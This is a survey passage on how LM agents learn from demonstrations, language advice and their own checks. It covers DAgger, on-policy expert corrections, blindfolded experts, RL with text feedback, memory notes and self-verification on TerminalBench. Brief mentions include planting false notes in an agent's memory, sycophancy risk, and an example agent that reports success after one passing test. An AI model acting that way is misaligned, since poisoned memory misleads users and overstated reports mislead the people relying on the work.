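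Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, looked for this drift in coding agents by comparing an expert model with two students trained on its demonstrations. They ran each model 50 times on ten problems, converted the history at every turn into a vector, and measured the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. Some of it may be harmless, because two agents can take different routes to the same fix.

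Newer theory is less pessimistic about long tasks. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, cite a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that limits how far a clone falls short of its expert to roughly:

$$\frac{R\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

R is the largest total reward a task can give, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could represent, δ is the chance that the limit fails to hold, and n is the number of demonstrations. For a task that is either passed or failed, R is 1 and the number of steps doesn't appear. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given, while the newer limit depends on the number of demonstrations, and a longer demonstration has more steps to learn from. Cloning can therefore work on long tasks if there are enough demonstrations. But Zisselman and colleagues note that results of this kind mostly cover one task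 at a time and an expert whose choice depends only on the current situation.

### Labelling the learner's own situations

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, deals with covariate shift by collecting the missing examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds:

1. The learner attempts the task, and the expert takes over on a random share β of the turns.
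2. For every situation that comes up, the expert gives the action she would take there.
3. Training adds these pairs of situations and actions to the pool from earlier rounds and fits the learner to the whole pool.
4. The next round uses a smaller β, so the learner acts more often by itself.

After the agent's faulty edit to the date parser, the engineer might label the correct next step as undoing the edit and searching for the callers. According to Li and colleagues, DAgger's worst-case error grows in proportion to T instead of T². DAgger still depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. If the agent has deleted the only copy of a customer's records, the engineer has no good action to suggest.

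In one of the original tests of DAgger, the expert was a person steering a car in a racing game. Such help is hard to arrange for agents. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues) describes keeping an expert available throughout training as expensive and inconvenient, whereas ordinary cloning only requires the expert to do the task a fixed number of times. Recent versions of DAgger for LLM agents therefore use a stronger model as the expert.

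Lauffer and colleagues let the student begin each task and switch to the expert at a random turn within the first 30. The expert receives the student's history as if it were its own and finishes the task. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug, and the expert then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. The student trains only on the expert's turns from attempts that pass the project's tests. Lauffer and colleagues call these records on-policy expert corrections.

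They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests that check the fix. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 961 of these corrections and 961 ordinary demonstrations solved 23 more problems than one trained on 2,000 ordinary demonstrations. With more ordinary demonstrations added, the best student scored 40.0%, up from 31.2% before this training. Almost all of that gain disappeared when the student also trained on its own part of each attempt, which left its score at 31.8%.

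Some attempts that passed the tests were still poor demonstrations because the agent had read the same files over and over before finding the answer. Leaving these attempts in the training data lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

The method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee because, after the switch, the expert's actions again determine which situations arise. Li and colleagues stay closer to DAgger. Their teacher and student alternate at random from turn to turn, and the teacher labels every turn, including the student's.

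On-policy distillation removes the teacher's turns. The student makes the whole attempt, and each token it writes gets a weight equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the weight is −2.30 and the token becomes less likely. If the student gave it 10% and the teacher 60%, the weight is +1.79 and the token becomes more likely. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, which a person can't supply and which Li and colleagues note are unavailable for closed models such as Gemini and GPT. A weak student also goes wrong quickly, so early in training the teacher mostly scores attempts that are already hopeless.

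Li and colleagues compared these methods on two small Qwen3 models. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last two columns give the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved, out of the 466 that ran on their system.

| Method | Who reaches the situations | Whose actions the agent learns from | Weight on each action | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
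| GRPO | Agent | Agent's | Advantage | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher | Teacher's | 1 | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Agent | Agent's | Log of teacher's probability minus log of agent's | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style | Both | Teacher's | 1 | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With the smaller model, DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points, or about 18 problems. That is a modest difference for one benchmark, but DAgger also led with the larger model and on a separate set of 100 problems. Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller model's choices differed from the teacher's in situations that the student reached by itself. As training continued, the gap narrowed and then widened for the cloned student but stayed narrow for the DAgger student, as the theory would predict.

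Their figures also give an idea of what cloning taught. Before training, the 4B model submitted patches for 52.1% of the problems, and about 21% of those patches were correct. After cloning, it submitted patches for 97.6% of the problems, and about 23% of them were correct. Most of the improvement came from finishing the task and submitting a patch more often. The small rise in the share of correct patches may understate what the model learned about fixing bugs, because the additional patches were probably for harder problems. With DAgger, that share rose to 28%.

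### When the demonstrator knows more than the agent

Compounding errors come from situations the demonstrator never reached. A demonstration can also fail in the first situation if the demonstrator acted on knowledge the agent doesn't have.

Suppose the engineer records herself connecting to the databases of many company projects. Each connection requires a port number, which identifies the service on a machine. She works with these projects every day, so she types the number from memory. It is 5432 in 70% of the projects and 5433 in the rest, and nothing on the screen shows which before she types it.

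The best a clone can do is give 5432 a probability of 70% and 5433 a probability of 30%. Its loss on this action will never fall below 0.61, no matter how many recordings it learns from. If it always takes its most probable action, it types 5432 and is wrong in 30% of the projects. If it picks at random in those proportions, it is wrong in 42%.

The agent could get the right port every time by opening the project's configuration file, which would take one extra step. The engineer never did this in the recordings, so training makes the agent less likely to do it. DAgger doesn't fix this, because when the engineer labels the situations the agent reaches, she still writes down the port she already knows.

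This gap is likely to be common in recordings of people. Wang and colleagues recorded annotators on their own computers, and people often remember where they saved a file. When Claude then writes the reasoning for opening a folder, it may invent a reason for a choice the annotator made from memory.

Typing a wrong port also affects what the agent does next. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega and colleagues argue that a model that acts by predicting the next action can mistake its own actions for evidence about the task, which they call a delusion. In the recordings, the port was always 5432 when the engineer typed 5432. The clone has learned this pattern, so after typing 5432 itself, it continues as if an expert had confirmed the number. It may copy 5432 into other files. If the connection fails, it may restart the database instead of checking the port, because the failures in the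 recordings all had other causes.

The probability that the port is 5432 is 100% if the engineer typed it, but still 70% if the clone did. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the agent's own actions as interventions, meaning that the agent can learn about the task only from the effects of what it does. Training an agent this way requires the expert to say what she would have done in the learner's place, and DAgger collects this kind of label. After the clone typed 5432, her labels would correct it in 30% of the projects, and it would learn that its own guess is not evidence of the right port. DAgger can therefore correct the delusion, even though it doesn't teach the agent to check the port. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem arises only when something hidden influenced the expert's actions, and that many domains may not be much affected.

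### Blindfolding the expert

One way to get demonstrations of exploration is to take away the demonstrator's extra knowledge. Zisselman and colleagues collected all their demonstrations from human experts and hid part of the view, so the experts had to explore to complete the task. The recordings kept the full view, so the cloned agents also saw what had been hidden from the experts.

The first tests used two video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. In the maze game, a mouse has to find cheese; in the other, the player collects keys to reach a gem. Ordinary experts saw the whole maze, while blindfolded ones saw only the area around the player. In the maze game, the blindfolded experts took 51.6 steps on average and the others 28.6. Clones of both groups did about equally well on the 200 levels used for training. On new levels, the blindfolded group's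 clone kept improving as training went on, while the other clone's score declined slightly. The ordinary experts' clone still failed to generalise when they supplied more than twice as many maze games to match the total number of steps, so longer recordings alone don't explain the difference.

In the second test, people steered a robot arm to insert pegs of different shapes into matching holes. For the blindfolded experts, software covered the hole in the camera image. In a further experiment, it added random noise to the whole image instead. The clones below learned from demonstrations with a square peg and a star-shaped peg, and were tested on those shapes and two new ones.

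| What the expert saw | Expert's success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Hole covered | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Strong noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Very strong noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |

An expert who can see that a hole is star-shaped turns the peg to fit a star, and copying that helps little with an elliptical hole. If the expert can't see the hole, they have to feel for it, and that method works with any shape. With very strong noise, the experts often failed, and the models trained to copy them did worse even on the training shapes.

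Zisselman and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the clone falls short on new tasks. One term is proportional to √(I/m), where I is the amount of information about the particular task that influences the expert's actions and m is the number of demonstrated tasks. Halving the information reduces this term as much as demonstrating twice as many tasks. Another term grows if the blindfold makes the expert choose worse actions. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, which fits the games but not the continuous movements of a robot arm.

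None of these experiments involved a language agent, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect in one. The game-playing networks started untrained, while an LLM's training data includes many accounts of people checking configuration files. The experiments also hid something from the expert that the learner could see. In the port example, the learner lacks the information, so blindfolding the demonstrator would only make the two equal. That equality might make the blindfold more useful, though, because a demonstrator who doesn't know the port has to look it up with the same tools the agent has.

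Software can't hide what the engineer already knows about the project. A company could ask someone new to the project to record the demonstrations, or randomize the port numbers beforehand. A model that sees only the agent's history is easier to blindfold, though it may remember well-known projects from training. Zisselman and colleagues found that each domain may require its own kind of blindfold, and that hiding too much can leave the expert searching almost at random.

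### Does imitation only memorise?

In these experiments, whether imitation led to memorisation depended on how the expert had behaved. The clones of fully informed experts did well on familiar mazes and badly on new ones, but the clones of blindfolded experts, trained the same way, generalised well. Some researchers claim that imitation memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, and only the first result fits what they say about imitation.

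Language agents can also apply some of what they learn by imitation to other tasks and operating systems. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the cloned coding agents solved more problems on a benchmark separate from their training tasks. Wang and colleagues found that recordings from Windows and macOS improved an agent's results on Ubuntu, although recordings from Ubuntu helped more.

The comparison by Li and colleagues is unfair to reinforcement learning. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, hardly improved either model, but it had 293 training tasks, while the other methods had 2,338 and could draw on a stronger teacher. The untrained models rarely succeeded, so GRPO had little to learn from. Choudhury's household agent started from a better position because it had already trained on example games, and reinforcement learning then made it much better at unfamiliar ones.

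Training a model on its own attempts doesn't guarantee improvement. When Lauffer and colleagues fine-tuned their 32-billion-parameter student on its own attempts that had passed the tests, its performance fell severely. The student was still imitating demonstrations, in this case its own. It copied everything in its successful attempts and learned nothing from the failed ones, whereas reinforcement learning also makes the actions in failed attempts less likely.

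In the port example, an agent that gets a point for each working connection earns 0.7 on average by typing 5432 and 1 by checking the configuration file first, so reinforcement learning would favour checking. But it can only reward checking if the agent sometimes does it, and training the agent to imitate the engineer has made that less likely.

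## Do agents learn from advice?

The engineer could fix the port problem with one sentence: "Look up the port in the project's configuration file." The agent would not have to discover this by chance or find it in a recording, but it would have to understand the advice, follow it, and still follow it in the next project.

### Why a sentence can carry more than a score

Suppose the agent has to fill in five settings with ten possible values each, and the program runs only if all five are right. If the engineer says only "failed", the agent may have to try all 100,000 combinations. If she names the first wrong setting, it needs at most ten tries per setting, or 50 in all. If she also gives the right value for that setting, five corrections are enough, and if she lists all five values at once, one correction is enough.

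Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, turn this intuition into a theory. In their model, the agent acts, reads some text about its action, and never sees the reward that measures its success. It has to find the right hypothesis, meaning a description of the task detailed enough to determine both the rewards and the feedback. The theory rests on three assumptions:

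1. The true hypothesis is among those the agent can consider, and the agent can work out from any hypothesis how good an action would be.
2. The agent can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a piece of feedback. A loss ℓ is zero if it is and positive if it isn't.
3. The feedback is unbiased. Single remarks may mislead, but on average no hypothesis fits the feedback better than the true one.

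Their measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, counts how many actions in a row can have an uncertain reward despite all the feedback so far. Suppose hypothesis η′ is true. The reward of an action a is still uncertain if some other hypothesis η meets both of these conditions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(a_i, O_i, \eta)\right] - \ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\right) \le \epsilon^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left|r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)\right| > \epsilon$$

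The a_i are the earlier actions, O_i is the feedback on each, ℓ^min is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves, and ε is a tolerance. The first condition means the earlier feedback is only weak evidence against η. The second means the two hypotheses still disagree about how good a is. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action is uncertain in this sense given the ones before it.

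For a solution of L steps with S options at each step, the dimension grows as S^L if the feedback is only pass or fail, as S × L if it locates the first mistake, and as L if it also gives the correction. If the feedback is the whole solution, the dimension stays constant. Most of the reduction comes from locating the mistake, which a step grade also does. In this example, then, words have an exponential advantage over a single outcome grade but not over step grades. Corrections reduce the dimension further, but only an adviser who knows the answer can give them.

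Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, text is never harder to learn from than rewards if it separates the hypotheses at least as well. A comment such as "this feels off" may not meet that condition, and random text makes the dimension infinite. The measure can overstate the difficulty. The dimension is also infinite when the text gives the best action but no information about the rewards, even though the agent can just take that action.

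Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that is roughly consistent with the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it follows the most optimistic hypothesis, which either leads to a good result or produces feedback that contradicts it. The total shortfall from the best action over T attempts grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks. In a version for language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote several hypotheses, proposed an action for each, and scored every action under every hypothesis. Using feedback from the games themselves, this version earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model following a single line of thought.

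The theory treats each attempt as a single action in an unchanging environment, so it doesn't cover a coding agent that takes two hundred steps. Its assumptions are also hard for human advice to meet. The date-parser agent might never consider that another office exists, or might take "check who calls a function" to mean only the function it has open. An engineer who is consistently wrong about the American date format would violate the third assumption.

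### Reading the advice and trying again

A fair test of whether a model can use advice in its context also needs attempts without advice, because the model may find the problem by itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes this comparison with a large and a small model on 1,000 naturalistic cases and 2,000 synthetic ones. The figures are the share of cases in which the new response resolved the issue.

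| Cases | Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Naturalistic | Small | 26% | 53% |
| Synthetic | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Synthetic | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The middle column shows that the large model could fix 70% of the naturalistic cases unaided. Without that column, readers would credit the feedback for those fixes. The small model gained more from feedback, but it still failed to fix 47% of the naturalistic issues after reading what was wrong.

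*Feedback Friction* (2025) studies this resistance to feedback. In its experiments, a solver model fails to incorporate all of the guidance that a feedback generator gives on its answers. The study rules out the solver's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, and finds no definitive cause. Changing how the solver samples its answers helps only modestly. The most promising remedy the paper proposes is to train the solver to be more receptive and the generator to give better guidance.

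Google DeepMind researchers found similar resistance in larger models. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models hard problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. After each wrong answer, a teacher model that could see the solution or the test results gave a hint without revealing the answer. Checks for leaked answers flagged about 0.3% of cases. Accuracy rose over the turns, and larger models generally gained more, but many problems remained unsolved after several hints.

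In one example from Klissarov and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong solution to a differential equation three times, the last time without any reasoning. They see this as a lack of "in-context plasticity", meaning that the model doesn't change its answer in response to new information. But it's hard to tell from the transcript whether the model failed because it ignored advice or because the advice was poor. The first hint rightly questioned the assumption that the solution becomes small, but the second asked the model to add a correction to that same small solution, which could not have led to the reference answer.

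### Training an agent to use advice

Klissarov and colleagues treat the use of advice as a skill that training can improve. Their method, RL2F, uses ordinary problems with checkable answers:

1. The student model answers, and a program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the reference solution and gives a hint.
3. The student tries again, up to a fixed number of turns.
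4. The student earns 1 if it reaches the right answer and 0 if it runs out of turns, and reinforcement learning updates its weights.

The teacher can be the same model as the student, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution. The student still gets hints at test time. Training makes it better at using hints but doesn't aim to store what any one hint said, so the engineer would still need to mention the configuration file.

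Gemma 3 12B, a small model, was trained to use hints on competition mathematics. On first attempts, it did about as well as versions trained by ordinary fine-tuning or single-answer reinforcement learning, but its lead grew with each hint. Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on harder mathematics, nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at using hints on a separate set of problems. Flash also improved in other subjects. Training raised its scores with hints from 20.5% to 23.6% on abstract puzzles, from 33.3% to 37.0% in competitive programming and from 42% to 56% on language puzzles. Single-answer reinforcement learning changed none of these scores by more than a percentage point.

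The trained model was then tested on ten tasks that involve several turns but no teacher, such as solving a maze or playing twenty questions. It beat both comparison models on seven of them and averaged nearly five points more than the untrained model. Much of that gain came from a word-grouping puzzle, where its score rose by 19 points. On code editing, the task closest to a coding agent's work, its score fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

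In another experiment, the student also learned to predict the teacher's criticism from the failed attempt alone. It could then criticize and revise its own answers, and it did better this way than with hints from the teacher who saw the solutions.

### Written guidance, in the prompt and in the weights

Companies usually write down advice that they want an agent to apply to every task. Developers keep it in skill documents and in files such as AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads when it starts work. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how much such guidance helps and then trained it into the model.

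One group of researchers wrote its own hints for two sets of tool-using tasks. In ToolQA, the agent looks up facts in sources such as flight tables and a citation network. In OfficeBench, it works with email, calendars and documents. With only the descriptions of the relevant tools, Llama 3.1 70B solved 66.1% of the ToolQA tasks and 17.2% of the OfficeBench tasks. When the researchers added worked examples and advice for the type of task at hand, it solved 96.9% and 89.1%. But an agent that handles every type of task has to find the relevant advice in a long document containing the hints for all of them, and this lowered the results to 88.4% and 81.3%.

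Their remedy is to make the model act as if it had read the hints. The teacher and the student start as the same model, but only the teacher has the hints h in its prompt. Training minimizes the difference between their choices of action a in each situation s:

$$\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s, h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s)\right)$$

In the first round, the teacher does the training tasks with the general hints, and the student learns to match the teacher without them. But the student's prompt keeps each section of the hints 10% of the time, so that the student doesn't lose the ability to follow instructions.

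The later rounds correct particular mistakes. The student works on the training tasks without hints, and people study its failures and describe each kind of mistake, such as including duplicates when listing the institutions behind a paper. Another model or a short program searches the trajectories for every step with the same mistake. At each of these steps, the teacher gets a hint such as "Remember to remove duplicate institutions" and produces better actions, which the student learns to choose without the hint. This is close to DAgger because the training examples start from situations that the student reached, but the expert is the model itself with a person's hint.

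| Agent | Hints in the prompt | ToolQA | ToolQA, new question types | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | For all tasks | 88.4% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | For all tasks | 92.8% | 87.1% | 89.9% |
| Llama after round 1 | None | 91.8% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Llama after round 2 | None | 95.7% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Llama after round 3 | None | 97.9% | 86.4% | 90.3% |

Two rounds of correction took 36 hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench. The total work was larger, because people also had to write the general hints, read the failed trajectories, and describe each mistake well enough for a program to find it. AI researchers who knew the method did this work, but Alakuijala and colleagues expect that machine-learning engineers could do it too.

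The main ToolQA test uses questions with the same wording as the training questions but different details. On question types held out of training, the trained agent still beat the untrained one given all the hints, but scored slightly below GPT-4o. The third round of training added 2.2 points on familiar types and only 0.6 on new ones, so the later hints may have been more specific to the training questions. On OfficeBench, the trained agent leads GPT-4o by less than one task.

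The method suits advice that holds across tasks. A model can learn to look up the port in the configuration file, but if the engineer's hint gives one project's port number, training on it would again produce a clone that types 5432 in every project.

### Learning from criticism during reinforcement learning

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) add advice to reinforcement learning. They also want the model to do well on its first attempt, before it receives any feedback. A straightforward method is to have the model answer, read a criticism and revise, and then reward both answers. This often improved the revision much more than the first attempt, because the model had learned to rely on the criticism.

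Their first method, self-distillation, trains the model to produce the revised answer straight from the original question. Each revision has an advantage based on the first attempts at that question:

$$A = R(\text{revised answer}) - \text{mean}\left(R(\text{first attempts})\right)$$

Suppose one of four first attempts is correct, and after criticism all four revisions are correct. If training compared the revisions with each other, as GRPO does, every advantage would be zero. If it instead compares them with the average reward of the first attempts, each revision has an advantage of +0.75, so the model learns to give the correct answer on the first attempt. The advantages reach zero only when the model no longer needs criticism to answer correctly.

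The second method, feedback prediction, adds a loss for failing to predict the criticism c of an answer y to a question x:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

The model learns very little from grades when nearly every attempt fails, but a criticism may contain fifty words describing the mistake, and the model learns something from predicting each word. This part of the training doesn't require the model to write the corrected answer.

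The learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote all the criticism. The table gives results on first attempts, without feedback.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
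| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (stories, score out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were large on puzzles, where the test resembled the training tasks, and small in mathematics. To test whether the words mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each criticism with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct, and self-distillation did clearly worse. But the criticisms came from a model about thirty times the learner's size and could also have passed on part of the solution, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the value of words from the value of a stronger model's knowledge. An adviser no more capable than the learner would make a stricter test. None of the tasks involved an agent using tools.

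### Keeping advice in a memory

An agent can also keep its lessons in an external memory. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on the banking tasks of τ-bench. An agent talks to a customer, played by GPT-5.2, and has to make the right changes in the bank's database. It can search the rules, which are spread over about 700 policy documents. The paper reports that even when the relevant documents are already in the prompt, the best models complete only about 40% of the tasks.

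The agent, Mistral Large, attempted each of 97 tasks four times. After an attempt, the benchmark's program gave feedback, and the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" for later attempts. In one group of runs, the feedback was only a verdict of right or wrong, and after a failure the agent could write what to avoid but could not claim to know the right action. In the other group, the program also gave a correction after each failure.

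| Feedback | Success over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Solved among the 84 the baseline never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 6.4% | 13 | 0 |
| Verdict | 10.3% | 16 | 5 |
| Correction | 17.0% | 32 | 22 |

The success rate was 1.6 times the baseline with the verdict and 2.6 times the baseline with the correction. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Each model also did better with the other's notes. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, compared with 17.0% with its own.

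The correction contains the verified sequence of actions for the task and a software-generated list of where the agent's own actions differed. The agent therefore sees the answer, writes a note about it and then attempts the same task again. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent is not simply storing answers, because every conversation unfolds differently and a note has to make sense to another model. But the customer's underlying problem stays the same, and the second model read the notes for the same 97 tasks.

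The first attempts are the best evidence on whether a lesson helps with a different task. The agent tried every task once before repeating any, so on the later tasks in that first round it could already use notes from most of the others. With corrections, it solved 9 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 6 for the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. It solved 23 on the fourth attempt. The notes helped when the same situation came up again, but there is little sign that they helped with different tasks. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each task depends on its own rule.

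Even after solving a task with the help of corrections, the agent solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% for the agent that got verdicts. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

### Training the adviser

Advice can also be hard to use because the adviser doesn't know what this particular agent needs. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) trains the adviser and leaves the agent unchanged. Its method, Caddie, stops the agent at a random point in a task and has a small model write 16 pieces of advice. The agent then continues from that point 16 times, once with each piece. Each piece of advice gets a reward of 1 if the agent then succeeds and 0 if it fails, and reinforcement learning makes the small model more likely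 to write the successful advice. Nobody has to judge whether the advice was right or write examples of good advice.

The agent and the adviser were both Qwen3-4B. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages, the agent succeeded 21.6% of the time alone and 46.9% with the trained adviser. It could consult the adviser up to three times per task. With advice from an untrained copy of the same model, it succeeded 23.3% of the time, and with advice from the much larger Kimi K3, 29.1%. In ALFWorld, a separately trained adviser raised success from 23.8% to 49.7%. Even after Polezhaev and colleagues trained the agent itself on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, an adviser trained for that agent added 14 points.

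The MuSiQue adviser also helped three larger agents it had not trained with. It raised Kimi K3's score from 38.6% to 51.0% when the agent was given the passages, but the gains were smaller and less consistent when agents had to search Wikipedia. In web research, the small agent did best when told to search for more evidence, because it tended to stop too early, while the larger Qwen3.8-27B did best when told to answer with what it had. A written guide that told every agent to search more would therefore help the small agent but could distract the larger one.

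The method requires the software to restore the exact situation for each piece of advice. This is easy in a text game but hard once an agent has, for example, emailed a customer. The method also suits only tasks that require further action, because if the adviser could solve a task outright, training would reward it for giving the answer.

### Who gave the advice, and was it right?

| Study | Who or what gave the feedback |
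|---|---|
| Alakuijala and colleagues | People, the researchers themselves; a model found where each corrective hint applied |
| Song and colleagues | A larger model |
| Klissarov and colleagues | A model that could see the solution or test results |
| Tablan and colleagues | The benchmark's program |
| Polezhaev and colleagues | A small model trained on the agent's later success |
| Xu and colleagues | The games |

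Only one of these studies had people advise a tool-using agent, and those people were specialists who could examine many failures before writing a hint. By contrast, an engineer who comments on one failed job may have misunderstood it. Several of the other advisers were also unusually reliable. Tablan and colleagues' program never gave a wrong verdict, and Klissarov and colleagues' teacher could see the solution. A student that earns rewards by following such a teacher has little chance to learn when to refuse a hint. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

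Polezhaev and colleagues found that unsuitable advice can make an agent perform worse. Qwen3.8-27B completed 74.4% of airline customer-service tasks alone, but only 62.5% when it could consult an untrained Kimi K3. It completed 49.4% with Agent-RRM, a model that other researchers had trained to criticize and score trajectories. There were only 20 airline tasks, each run eight times, but advice also lowered performance on 200 MuSiQue questions, where Kimi K3's score fell from 38.6% to 30.2% when another copy of the model advised it.

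Bad advice can also be deliberate. Tayal and colleagues warn that someone could plant false notes in an agent's memory and so change its behaviour in later sessions.

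## How well do agents check their own work?

Someone has to notice a mistake before they can give advice about it. If agents found their own mistakes, people would have less to correct. The agent that broke the date parser reported success because one test passed. An ordinary benchmark can't show how reliably a passing test indicates correct work, because it grades only the final result and not the work at the time the agent checked it.

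### Grading the first complete solution

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, graded the work at that earlier point too. They gave ten models the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, which an agent carries out by typing commands, and had each model attempt every task three times. Their analysis of a trajectory has four steps:

1. Three language models read the record, without the official result, and find the command that first completed a solution, whether right or wrong.
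2. The same models note whether the agent then gathered evidence about that solution, for example by running a test or printing an output file, and whether the evidence exposed an error. A remark such as "looks correct" doesn't count.
3. A program replays the agent's commands in a fresh environment, stops at the first complete solution and runs the official test on it.
4. The official result for the finished work shows whether the agent ended up with a correct solution.

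In one trajectory, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Its first complete proof was wrong. The agent ran Coq, read the error message, changed one step and ran Coq again. Its final proof passed the official test.

| Question | Average | Range over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent check its first complete solution? | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
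| If the solution was wrong, did the checks expose an error? | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| If the checks indicated an error, was the solution really wrong? | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| If the solution was right, did it pass the checks? | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| If it passed the checks, was it right? | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| If the checks exposed a real error, was the final result right? | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

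The labels count an error as exposed if a check showed it, even if the agent didn't notice. For example, the agent might have read an output file that visibly contradicted the task and missed the contradiction. The agent may therefore have overlooked some of the errors it didn't repair. The labels also contain mistakes. On 20 trajectories that people had reviewed, the three models matched the human labels between 77% and 87% of the time.

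Despite these weaknesses, the work agents did after their first solution raised accuracy from 31.9% to 57.3%, and every model gained at least 14.6 percentage points. Multiplying each model's rates together suggests that nearly three-quarters of the gain came from repairing errors exposed by the first round of checks. The rest presumably came from later checks and changes, which the detection rate doesn't count.

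The low accuracy of first solutions is less worrying because Luo and colleagues count the earliest complete solution, even if the agent called it preliminary. Programmers also run first drafts they expect to fail.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a solution is right once it has passed:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

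Agents' self-checks pass 90.3% of right solutions and about 38.6% of wrong ones, if we ignore the few checks that gave no usable result. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 90.3/38.6, or 2.34. Of the solutions that pass, 51.5% are right, which gives odds of 51.5/48.5, or 1.06. The odds before the check must then have been 1.06/2.34, or 0.45, which means about 31% of first solutions were right.

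Luo and colleagues measured 31.9%. The same calculation with the error signals gives about 33%. The figures differ slightly because each rate is an average over ten models, and averaged rates needn't satisfy Bayes' rule even when each model's own rates do.

With the measured figure, 319 of every 1,000 first solutions are right, and 288 of those pass the checks. Of the 681 wrong ones, 263 also pass, so only 52% of the 551 passing solutions are right. A failure is much more informative, because few right solutions fail. For 90% of passing solutions to be right, with the same first solutions, the checks would have to catch about 95% of the wrong ones.

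The value of a pass also depends on how good the agent is at the task. A solution that passed was right 64.2% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 29.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, because 49.2% of GPT-5.5's first solutions were right, compared with 12.0% of Qwen3.5-9B's. GPT-5.5 exposed a smaller share of its wrong solutions, 49.6% compared with 69.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, perhaps because a stronger model's remaining errors are subtler.

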